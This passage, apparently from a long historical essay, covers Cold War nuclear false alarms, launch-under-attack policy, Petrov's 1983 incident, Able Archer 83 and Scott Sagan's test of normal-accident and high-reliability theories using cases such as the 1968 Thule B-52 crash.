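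People also often followed their checklists over the sensor data. On 3 June, evidence against an attack was available almost from the start. The satellite and radar indications appeared on the same boards as the false numbers, as Brown pointed out, and NORAD had told SAC that it saw nothing. SAC's duty officer still alerted the crews because his instructions required it on any indication. The Pentagon's duty officer opened a higher-level conference to end an incident that everybody thought was a false alarm, and this sent an aircraft up over the Pacific. On 6 June, SAC sounded the alarm for a fault that NORAD was trying to reproduce, then kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

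Brown answered that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to get them ready on any warning, however unlikely. A late alert might mean losing the force, which was worse than wasting some fuel and sleep on a needless one. By that reasoning, a duty officer who stopped to weigh the probabilities would be doing his job badly. The senators agreed, but they also asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and whether controllers had enough training to balance their checklists against their own judgement.

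The argument for an immediate alert is good when checking takes time, but weaker when the direct sensor data are on the same board and take seconds to read. SAC in effect conceded this with its new rule, which required the duty officer to make the comparison he could skip under his old instructions.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission at once, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He suggested James Schlesinger, a former Republican Secretary of Defense, as chairman, partly to keep him from criticising the administration that summer. Odom's larger complaint was about plans that required quick decisions. He wanted command arrangements that could survive a very large attack, so that a President could respond when he chose rather than within "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

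## 1977 to 1983: launch under attack and the Soviet false alarm

Odom's complaint about quick decisions applied above all to launch under attack, which meant firing missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads arrived. Once the war plan included this option, a false warning could start a nuclear war if no one caught the error before it reached the President.

### How the option entered the war plan

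SAC's planners had considered firing on warning in 1968 because they worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to keep American missiles from launching. They concluded that it was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", according to an SAC history published by the National Security Archive (2019). Soon afterwards a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, collected arguments against the idea. Half of the initial reports from one kind of long-range radar were false, but he thought the coming infrared satellites might give only one false alarm a year. That rate made the idea look more practical, though it would still be far too high for a country that fired on satellite data alone.

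Soviet missiles then became accurate enough to threaten the silos. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a paper on where to base the next American missile, quoted Harold Brown's warning that new SS-18 missiles, with ten warheads each, would put most of the silos at risk "within a year or two". People who shared this fear called the period ahead a "window of vulnerability". Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, illustrated it with charts that assumed two warheads would reliably destroy one Minuteman silo. On that assumption, 200 SS-18s could destroy all 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and each SS-18 would use its ten warheads to eliminate up to 15 American warheads.

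This fear had a firmer basis than the fears of a bomber gap and a missile gap, because the Soviet Union really was deploying the missiles. But it was harder to show that they would tempt Soviet leaders to attack. In an interview for the broadcaster WGBH, one critic objected that Nitze's argument ignored some 600 missiles on American submarines.

In June 1978 a Pentagon study found that the United States could already launch under attack and that this might strengthen deterrence. But it rejected the tactic as a substitute for less vulnerable missiles. It stated that even if a President could decide in a few minutes, "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A separate review of targeting recommended a launch-under-attack option for land-based missiles as an interim measure, to be ready in 1981 or 1982. Planners added such an option to the war plan on 1 October 1979.

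The false radar warning off Oregon came two days later, and that autumn Odom urged Brzezinski to have the option removed. He did not trust the warning systems to show that an attack on the silos had begun. He also objected that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions might destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. The National Security Archive thinks his memorandum probably did not get past Brzezinski.

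### The time available

*MX Missile Basing* (1981), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, gave a timeline for an attack in which Soviet submarines and land-based missiles fired at the same time. The deadline in the table combines the study's figures with a 1975 RAND estimate that American missiles would be safely in the air seven minutes after a President decided to launch them.

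| Minutes after the Soviet launch | Event |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 5 to 10 | Submarine missiles could hit Washington |
| 8 to 15 | Submarine missiles could hit command posts in the central United States |
| About 15 | Radars predict accurately where the warheads will land |
| About 23 | Last moment for a decision |
| About 30 | The first warheads reach the silos |

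A President who waited for radar confirmation would have about eight minutes left, if he was alive and could be reached. In 1979 officers had needed six to eight minutes to reject the simulated attack, so they would probably have caught a false warning of that kind in time. The alert of 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes, longer than an ICBM's flight, although NORAD had judged the data false after about 15 minutes.

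Defense officials doubted in 1981 that launch under attack would work in practice. In one of their scenarios, submarine missiles could begin destroying American communications three and a half minutes after the first one left the water, before any procedure could get an order out. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who studied these arrangements for decades, reached a similar conclusion about today's forces. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) called launch on warning "infeasible and unsafe".

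### The case for the option

Supporters valued the option mainly because it might prevent an attack. In 1970, before he was Secretary of Defense, Brown argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a strike on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Soviet leaders would have started a nuclear war and destroyed only empty silos. A State Department analyst added that Soviet officials could detect the American ability to launch in time, so it would deter them even if Washington announced nothing.

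The United States was deliberately unclear about whether it would launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow guessing. President Reagan's later directive on nuclear planning ruled out irrevocable reliance on launch on warning, but it also told officials to leave Soviet planners unsure of the American response.

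Launch under attack also had practical attractions. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the better sensors and communications it required would cost billions of dollars, while other ways of protecting the new MX missile would cost tens of billions. The MX missiles could go into existing silos. The United States would also lose little militarily by retaliating at once, since the targets would be the same in the first minutes as in the first days.

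These arguments work well when a Soviet leader is coolly considering a deliberate attack, but they don't address own-system risk. The readiness that makes the threat believable also makes a mistake easier to carry out. The RAND analysts of 1975 recognized both effects. They wanted the United States to develop the capability for its deterrent value, but did not think the survival of land-based missiles important enough to justify depending on it.

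### Whether the demand for proof weakened

Blair charged more specifically that launch under attack weakened the requirement to confirm that an attack was under way or had already occurred, according to the National Security Archive. The documents partly support him. In 1970 a defence panel doubted that any President could be sure of an attack without confirmation of nuclear explosions. After launch under attack entered the war plan, the Joint Chiefs defined it as a launch after warning but "prior to first impact", which leaves no time to wait for an explosion.

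Some proof of an attack might still have been available. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that submarine warheads would explode on American territory well before the deadline for launching missiles from the silos, and that instruments could detect the explosions. In an attack on the silos alone, though, the first explosion would come too late.

Explosions are important evidence because people can check for them without relying on warning instruments. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having landed, and someone could have disproved this by telephoning almost any of the targets. An officer who sees only tracks of missiles in flight has to check one set of instruments against another.

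It is hard to establish from public records how much the safeguards weakened. The Pentagon classified one of Blair's studies so highly that researchers have been unable to find it.

### How one side's precautions could alarm the other

American precautions might also have caused a Soviet error. When reporters asked a Pentagon official about this in June 1980, the official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Press' *Second false 'alert'* (1980) reported that the Soviet news agency TASS claimed the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes. TASS had propaganda reasons to exaggerate, but the Pentagon official had no information to contradict it.

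The political scientist Paul Bracken described the problem as one of coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part quickly spreads and grows in the others. Bracken argued in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that warning systems had joined the American and Soviet arsenals into "a single gigantic nuclear system". Each side could detect the other's alerts almost at once and had to protect itself before it knew what they meant.

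How far alerts escalate depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose the United States raises its alert by one unit, and each side then answers every increase by the other with one half as large. Each increase is smaller than the last, so the American level settles at about 1.3 units. If each side answers with nine-tenths as much, it settles at about 5.3. If each matches the other in full, the alerts keep rising until someone stops them. Bracken thought that reactions stayed small in peacetime, and that a crisis would strengthen them and remove the checks that normally limited them.

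He therefore worried more about several events happening at once than about a single faulty chip, which he thought was less likely to cause war than it had been 25 years earlier. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders in Europe received four unrelated reports, each of which made the others more believable. The unidentified jets reported over Turkey were swans, and the 100 Soviet fighters reported over Syria were a smaller escort for Syria's president. A British bomber reported shot down had broken down, and a Soviet fleet reported leaving the Black Sea was on a planned exercise.

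Bracken's example of the two forces interacting directly is less alarming. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. SAC raised the alert at several bases and dispersed bombers, partly to show that the Navy had found the submarines. The submarines soon moved away. Both sides read the signals correctly, and the alert faded.

His argument about escalation relied on 1914, when European armies' mobilisations triggered one another. The comparison is imperfect because mobilisation in 1914 led straight into plans for attack, while bombers can return to their bases. It fits missiles better, since a government that expects to lose its silos has a reason to fire before it is certain it is under attack.

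### The Soviet search for signs of attack

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared a nuclear first strike. The United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could destroy their command posts within minutes. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing such a strike. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

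KGB and military intelligence officers in Western capitals received lists of things to watch, including how many windows were lit at government ministries at night, whether officials were moving their families and whether blood banks were building up stocks. Much of what historians know about the instructions comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence.

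Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. But headquarters had asked for indicators, and an officer who sent none seemed idle or politically unreliable. So they sent alarming reports that they themselves discounted, and headquarters took these as grounds for more concern. If ministry windows are lit equally often whether or not anyone is planning a war, even a hundred reports of lit windows are no evidence of war planning.

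### 26 September 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing 269 people. Relations with Washington were very bad that month. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, assessing data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, which had entered service only the year before.

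The computer reported that a missile had been launched from a base in the United States, and rated the report highly reliable. It then reported four more, and the warning on the display changed from "launch" to "missile attack". Petrov later said he thought the chances of a real attack were about even, but he told his superiors by telephone that it was a false alarm.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave most Soviet targets untouched and invite retaliation. He knew the system was new and had faults. Operators watching the satellite's optical images could not see a rocket's flame. Ground radars also showed nothing, but missiles from the United States would not have risen above their horizon for about another 10 minutes, so Petrov had to report before the radars could confirm or rule out an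 attack.

Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rocket's flame would show against dark space instead of the bright Earth. That night the Sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up in a way the designers had not allowed for. All five apparent launches came from this same error, so the later four should not have made anyone more confident that an attack was under way.

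Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles was sensible but not conclusive. American war plans included smaller attacks, and a first salvo might have been meant for a few command posts. His reasoning also depended on the fault happening to show only a few missiles. If his screen had shown 1,400, as NORAD's had in November 1979, he would have lost his best reason to think the alarm was false.

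Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His commanders and the General Staff could have waited for radar data to check his report, and Andropov, the Soviet leader, would have had to approve any retaliation. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no one would have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system, but Moscow has never fully disclosed its procedures.

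Petrov's decision mattered more if the Soviet Union was prepared to fire before warheads landed. Blair (2014) wrote that it had followed the United States into an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning, and a CIA study also described such a doctrine. Under that policy, a wrong report from Petrov would have left the next officers very little time. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian forces whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that the Soviet Union had no such posture. He says its missiles could launch within about three minutes even after surviving a nuclear strike, so a fast launch did not require firing on warning. If he is right, the alarm was several steps further from war than the popular story suggests.

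### Perimeter

Soviet engineers were meanwhile developing Perimeter, a system to allow retaliation even if an American strike killed the leaders before they could order it. It is often called the "dead hand". Blair described it as having "automated retaliation", while the National Security Archive calls it semi-automatic. Under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and no contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

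Former Soviet officers have said that Perimeter went on duty in early 1985, so it played no part in Petrov's alarm. They have also said that its designers considered removing people entirely and decided against it. Russia has not released the documents that would show how the system worked, how it changed later or what discretion the officers had.

It is therefore uncertain whether Perimeter made war more or less likely. It gave enormous power to a few people cut off from their superiors, which made Blair uneasy when he learned of it. But leaders who trusted it would have had less need to fire on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. Odom had wanted something similar for American Presidents when he asked for command arrangements that could survive an attack. The United States had partly met this need by giving senior commanders advance authority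 to launch under certain conditions, an exception to the rule that only the President could give the order. According to Blair, the Soviet leadership refused to give its commanders such authority.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. According to a British intelligence report quoted by the National Security Archive, the 1983 exercise had new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert. In earlier years the exercise had started at general alert.

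During the exercise, American intelligence learned that a Soviet air army in Central Europe had gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, did not recommend raising the American alert in response. In Bracken's terms, he kept the two alerts from reinforcing each other, though he acted on partial information and did not know how seriously to take the Soviet move.

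In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The agencies attributed much of the Soviet talk of war to efforts to influence Western opinion. Perroots disagreed. As he retired in January 1989, he circulated a memorandum in which he asked what might have happened if American forces had begun their own precautionary alert.

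His memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to reopen the question. After more than 75 interviews, the board concluded in 1990 that Soviet officials had been "genuinely worried by Able Archer" and that some Soviet forces had apparently prepared to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. It criticised the agencies for assuming that Soviet leaders were as certain as the Americans that the United States would not start a war.

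Historians are still divided. War on the Rocks (2021) argued that American reports cannot settle what Warsaw Pact leaders believed, and that Eastern bloc intelligence files and interviews with senior Soviet officials do not show that an exercise nearly escalated out of control. The National Security Archive points to a Soviet military journal of February 1984, which said that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from real preparations for attack. The CIA study that described the Soviet launch doctrine did not settle how much of the "war scare" was real fear and how much of it Soviet institutions had exploited for their own ends.

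The two positions overlap more than they seem to. A Soviet air force might prepare nuclear weapons as a precaution while leaders in Moscow did not intend to use them, so evidence that the Soviets were worried does not show that an order to attack was coming. The case that war was close in November 1983 is weak, but there is a stronger case that a precautionary American alert would have been dangerous. Two senior CIA officials accepted that second point when they answered Perroots in 1989.

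The State Department printed Perroots's memorandum in an official history in February 2021, then took the volume offline. The volume returned in January 2025 with 15 pages on Able Archer missing (Reader Supported News, *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*). A State Department official attributed the removal to court rulings that let the CIA withhold the original memorandum. The National Security Archive, which had brought the case, published its own copies of the missing pages in November 2025.

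## 1984 to 1993: two theories of accidents and Sagan's test of them

Officers caught the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 before anyone fired, and Harold Brown said people would catch all such errors in future. In the 1980s social scientists argued about whether any organisation could catch every error for decades. They drew their evidence mostly from nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and other hazardous technology, and in 1993 Scott Sagan applied their theories to American nuclear forces.

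### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators had stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Cooling water was escaping, but the instruments seemed to show that the reactor had too much of it, so the operators cut back the emergency supply.

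Each fault was ordinary, but nobody in the control room could understand the combination in time. Perrow wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Perrow thought that two properties together made such accidents inevitable in the long run. Sagan defines them in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book in which he debates the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. A system has high interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in many ways that nobody planned and that people cannot readily understand. It is tightly coupled when its steps must happen in a fixed order and on time, with little slack. Complexity produces unexpected combinations of faults, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. A university has mainly the first property, because most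 of its problems can wait, while a dam has mainly the second, because it can fail quickly but engineers know most of the ways that could happen.

Perrow also argued that no style of management suits a system with both properties. People who face unexpected interactions need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires everyone to carry out prescribed steps immediately. SAC's duty officer faced this conflict on 3 June 1980, when his instructions required an immediate alert but the strange numbers on his screen gave him a reason to stop and think.

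"Normal" in Perrow's title means inevitable, not frequent. Robertson's short review of Sagan's book, also titled *The Limits of Safety*, explains that the theory treats serious accidents as a rare but inevitable part of running hazardous technology.

### The aircraft carrier as a counterexample

High reliability theory came largely from researchers at Berkeley, who looked for organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's prediction. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, named three: the managers of a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy carriers. The researchers spent long periods at sea on two carriers, under four captains.

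The usual summary of this research lists four conditions for high reliability: leaders put safety first, the organisation has backups for its people and equipment, well-trained crews on the spot can act without waiting for permission, and everyone learns from errors and practice. Sagan wrote that the theory's supporters assumed only that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in Understanding Society), not that people are perfectly rational.

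Aircraft carriers supplied unusually good evidence because researchers could count both the attempts and the failures. An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable, and four engines below deck control how hard the cable pulls. Separate teams set each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight. If the setting is too high, the cable can tear out the aircraft's hook, and if it is too low, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen as the teams repeat the settings. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise, which took about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million settings.

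The crews achieved this even though almost all of them left within 40 months and half the officers changed every year. The researchers thought the turnover helped, because constant training kept people from becoming complacent. They also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma about management. A carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but the most junior sailor on the flight deck must stop operations if he sees a danger, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong.

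This evidence has limits, some of which appear in the same article. The Enterprise had recently run aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because her exercise combined two demanding ones usually held separately. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies covered subunits, and that flight operations are only one of a carrier's tasks, alongside navigation and weapons handling. An excellent record on the flight deck therefore does not show that the ship's navigation is reliable, still less that the whole Navy is.

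The larger difficulty is that nuclear commanders cannot practice the way carrier crews do. On a busy day, a carrier's crews set the engines 600 to 1,000 times. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet Navy, which had no experience of large carriers, to lose some lives while it learned. Nuclear commanders can rehearse an alert as often as they like, but they cannot learn from a series of small accidental wars.

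### How Sagan set the theories against each other

Someone who accepted either theory could expect decades without an accidental nuclear war, so Sagan looked for disagreements between the two that he could check in the archives.

| Matter | What high reliability theorists would expect | What Perrow and Sagan would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders' concern for safety governs what units do | Units also pursue readiness, budgets and careers, sometimes at the expense of safety |
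| Backups | Independent backups catch failures | Backups add complexity, hide faults and sometimes cause failures |
| Discipline | Training keeps crews within the rules | Loyalty also leads crews to conceal violations |
| Near-accidents | The organisation investigates and changes its practices | The organisation blames operators, hears little from them and repeats its mistakes |

The conflicts of interest in the table were Sagan's addition. Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* rested mainly on the structure of the technology. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Le Coze, 2015) reports that critics found this technological determinism too narrow to explain such a social phenomenon. Sagan's version partly meets that criticism, because he also asks who benefits from building a dangerous system and who would suffer from an honest report about it.

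Sagan regarded the American military as a tough test of his pessimism. It was highly professional and under strong civilian control, so any problems he found there were likely to be worse in other countries. SAC also had money, carefully selected crews, constant drills and every reason to avoid an accident. But the test was easy in another respect, because nuclear forces that had to retaliate within minutes were about as complex and tightly coupled as any system, and Perrow would have expected trouble there first.

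According to Robertson, Sagan tested the theories on the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the Thule bomber crash. He used later events, such as the nuclear alert of October 1973, to check whether anyone had learned from earlier errors. He found that commanders had not changed the relevant procedures after the 1962 incidents at Malmstrom, Vandenberg and Moorestown, and that they repeated accident-prone operations in 1973.

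### The bomber that watched the radar

Sagan's main case on backups concerned the radar station at Thule, Greenland. If the station suddenly stopped reporting, SAC reasonably wanted to know whether a line had broken or the Soviets had attacked. NORAD installed "bomb alarms" at the base, sensors that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted to be completely sure, and also wanted a source of warning that it controlled itself, so it kept a B-52 circling over Thule on a mission called "Hard Head". The crew could look down and report whether the base was still there. A B-52 near Thule had made such a report when SAC lost its lines in November 1961.

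Robert McNamara tried to cut the airborne alert flights in 1966, which would have saved $123 million a year, according to *Thule 1968* on the aviation website MiGFlug. SAC and the Joint Chiefs resisted, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. SAC quietly assigned one of the four to watch the radar station at Thule. The bombers on this mission carried hydrogen bombs because they belonged to the alert force, although watching the station did not require them.

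The aircraft over Thule on 21 January 1968 was a B-52G from Plattsburgh, New York, with the call sign "Hobo 28", according to The Aviationist's *On This Day in 1968 A B-52 Crashed in Greenland* (2014). It carried four bombs with yields of up to 1.45 megatons each. About six hours into the flight the crew complained of the cold, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's* (2026). Major Alfred D'Amario had put foam cushions in the cabin, and they caught fire when the crew drew in hotter air. The crew could not put out the fire and bailed out, and six of the seven survived. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing B-52G-100-BW Stratofortress 58-0188* gives a faulty heater as the cause and places the crash 7.5 miles west of the base.

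When the bomber hit the sea ice, the high explosive in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. About 70 specialists flew in to measure radiation and search for the weapons. *The Broken Arrow Project* reports that they found bomb parts around ten days later, within 1,000 feet of the aircraft's path. Crews shipped the contaminated ice to the United States and the bomb parts to the Texas plant that had built them. Denmark, which owned Greenland and banned nuclear weapons there, protested publicly. But a Danish prime minister had secretly gone along with American deployments years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”*.

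Sagan argued that if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion close to the radar, it would have looked like an attack to officers in Nebraska and Colorado. The station would have stopped reporting, the bomb alarms would have signalled a nuclear explosion, and the bomber would have stopped answering its radio. SAC relied on these three sources to tell an attack from a broken line, and one American accident would have made all three misleading. Sagan found that nobody at SAC or the Pentagon had imagined this.

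Accidental war would have required several further failures. The conventional explosive in four bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion, which is some evidence that the weapons resisted this kind of accident. An accidental nuclear explosion might also have been much smaller than the full yield, and at 7.5 miles it might have left the radar working. Officers could have noticed that Thule had tracked no approaching missile and asked the sister radars in Alaska and England. But the United States had no infrared warning satellites in service to confirm whether missiles had been launched, and SAC planned to launch its bombers on warning.

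J. Jason Wentworth relays a more alarming version from his late friend Gary Moore, who worked at Thule in the building where the submarine cable came ashore. The bomb-alarm lines also ran through that building. Moore remembered the bomber narrowly missing it, which is hard to reconcile with a crash 7.5 miles away unless he meant that the empty aircraft had passed overhead. A direct hit would have cut the cable and the alarm lines together, but it would not have triggered the signal for a nuclear explosion.

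McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the airborne alert aircraft within days of the crash, and civilian officials then ended the programme. Sagan's most damaging finding about learning may be that SAC still kept plans to send nuclear-armed B-52s over Thule in a future crisis. An unarmed aircraft would have provided nearly all the benefit of the mission, and the crash had given SAC an obvious reason to use one.

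### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose a warning station has one communication channel that fails once in every 1,000 uses. If the station adds a second channel that fails equally often and for unrelated reasons, both will fail together once in a million uses (0.001 × 0.001).

If 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the failure of a shared relay station, that cause alone disables the pair 50 times in a million (0.05 × 0.001). The remaining failures are independent and coincide about 0.9 times in a million. The pair therefore fails about 51 times as often as multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

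| Channels | All fail, with independent causes | All fail, with 5 per cent of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 19,600 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 20,000 |

A second channel is still worth having, since it makes a total failure about 20 times less likely. A third adds almost nothing if it shares the same weakness. Reducing the shared failures from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would make the pair about 8 times more reliable without adding any equipment.

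Backups that guard against missing an attack can also increase false alarms. Suppose five independent sensors each give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, and any one of them can raise the alarm. The chance that none does is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1 per cent, so the system gives a false alarm about 4.9 per cent of the time. If officers wait for two sensors to agree, that falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if each sensor detects nine attacks in ten, waiting for two to agree raises the chance of missing an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,200.

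The bomber that served as a backup at Thule could also cause the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent. Suppose the lines to the base failed once a year, and officers would mistake the failure for an attack 1 time in 10,000 without a bomber overhead and 1 time in 100,000 with one. The mission would then improve safety only if the bomber's own chance of producing a convincing false attack was below about 1 in 11,000 a year. These numbers are invented, but SAC's planners would have needed a comparison like this, and they couldn't have made it without first imagining the accident.

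In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites. Besides shared failures, he described "social shirking", in which people relax because they expect someone else to do the checking, and "overcompensation", in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Shirking fits an incident of August 2007, when ground crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, and the pilots flew them to Louisiana without knowing they carried nuclear warheads. In *On the Brink*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* for The American Scholar, Sagan wrote that nobody checked the missiles because everyone assumed that somebody else would.

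In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that the results show only the need to think carefully about numbers, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Sagan had acknowledged as much. The calculation above supports Bunn on the second channel and Sagan on the third.

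### Why organisations lost the lessons

Sagan attributed the failure to learn largely to the way organizations assign blame. When something goes wrong, senior officers have an incentive to blame an operator, because doing so clears the officers themselves and costs less than changing a procedure or a design. Operators know this and avoid reporting incidents when they can, so their superiors learn of only some of the problems.

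The missile explosion near Damascus, Arkansas, is an example of this process. On 18 September 1980 a 21-year-old repairman dropped a socket from a wrench, and it fell about 70 feet and pierced the skin of a Titan II missile. Fuel sprayed into the silo. The local commander wanted to open the silo and let the vapour out, but SAC's headquarters overruled him. Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went in, and when Livingston switched on a fan, a spark ignited the vapour. The explosion killed Livingston and threw the nine-megaton warhead some 200 yards from the silo. The Secretary of the Air Force called the Titan "a perfectly safe system to operate". The Air Force announced that nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan, but Kennedy strongly disputed this.

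Sagan argues that the culture high reliability theorists admired can make this worse. People who are proud of their unit may worry about its reputation, dismiss critics inside and outside it, and cover up mistakes. The altered evidence at Malmstrom is consistent with this. Military secrecy made such cover-ups easier because few outsiders could check.

Sagan also argued that organisations sometimes add backups for the wrong reasons. A new device shows that leaders are doing something after an accident, and it may bring a unit more money and independence. SAC's wish for its own source of warning from Thule fits this pattern, although officers could also have wanted it because they distrusted NORAD's equipment.

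Sagan's own review contains evidence that the nuclear organisations could learn from accidents. He credits Damascus and other incidents with important improvements, including solid-fuel missiles, explosives that are harder to set off by accident, and switches that keep a dropped or burning warhead from detonating. Engineers at Sandia had designed these switches and persuaded the Pentagon to adopt them, often over the objections of senior Air Force officials who feared a loss of readiness. But the organisations learned slowly, and more readily about hardware than about how they operated it, and the pressure to change often came from people outside the command that ran the weapons.

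### Replies to Sagan, and how far anyone could test the theories

La Porte and Rochlin complained that Sagan had drawn a false dichotomy and made a straw man of their work. The complaint has some merit. In 1987 they had agreed that "normal" accidents were "as well grounded in experience as in theory", and had called their own conclusions preliminary. They had set out to explain how a few unusual organisations performed so well, which is a more modest aim than proving that any well-run organisation can be safe. Sagan's evidence does much more damage to that broader claim than to their explanation of those few organisations.

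Perrow wrote in a review of *The Limits of Safety* that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Other specialists were less satisfied with either school. Dulac, Marais and Leveson argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that findings from high reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Yet according to Understanding Society, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies the same features of accidents as Perrow, is more confident than he was that better design and organisation can control them.

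Some writers tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to Perrow, reports that he rejected this. He insisted that complexity and coupling do not depend on time, and that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices.

That makes his theory hard to refute, since he calls accidents inevitable without saying when they will happen. High reliability theory is hard to refute for a similar reason, because its supporters can say after any failure that the organisation lacked one of the conditions. They could fairly point out that they recommend *independent* backups, and that the nuclear-armed bomber circling above the alarm at Thule was not independent of it. Sagan answers that complexity hides such connections from the people who add the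 backups. To decide between these views, someone would have to judge before an accident whether the backups were independent, and then wait to see whether that judgement was right.

The two sides also read the same near-miss differently, because a false warning that officers caught shows both that errors kept arising and that a safeguard worked. Sagan chose cases in which things had gone wrong, while the Berkeley researchers chose organisations that were doing well, so a failure rate can't be calculated from either set. That would require a full count of attempts and failures. Such a count exists for the carriers' engine settings, but NORAD kept no log of its computer faults before June 1980.

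The absence of an accidental nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance had been 1 in 1,000 each year, the probability of 40 years without such a war would have been 96 per cent. At 1 in 100 each year, it would still have been 67 per cent. The outcome was therefore less than one and a half times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Waltz nevertheless found the record reassuring. He argued that states had so far controlled their weapons and had every incentive to go on doing so. Sagan replied that this confuses what rational states should do with what real ones will do, and he compared the Cold War to a walk across thin ice that two countries happened to survive.

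Sagan's final verdict on the American organisations was generous. In a passage that *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces, he wrote that they had controlled the weapons "with less success than we knew", but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected. He thought the problems he had found showed the limits of the safety any organisation could achieve with such weapons on alert, rather than incompetence.

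In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he therefore proposed loosening the coupling. He wanted the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, store weapon parts away from the missiles and aircraft, and put civilian organisations in charge of the warheads. An officer who believed a false warning would then have nothing ready to fire, regardless of his training. The drawback is on the "always" side of the dilemma, because a government would need much longer to retaliate and would have to protect its stored weapons from attack in the meantime.

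## 1993 to today: how close the near-misses came

Sagan documented how safeguards failed, but he did not measure how close any failure came to causing nuclear war. Writers since 1993 have disagreed about this. Some credit luck, or people who broke the rules at the right moment, with preventing war, while others credit the safeguards and ordinary caution.

### Luck, disobedience and caution

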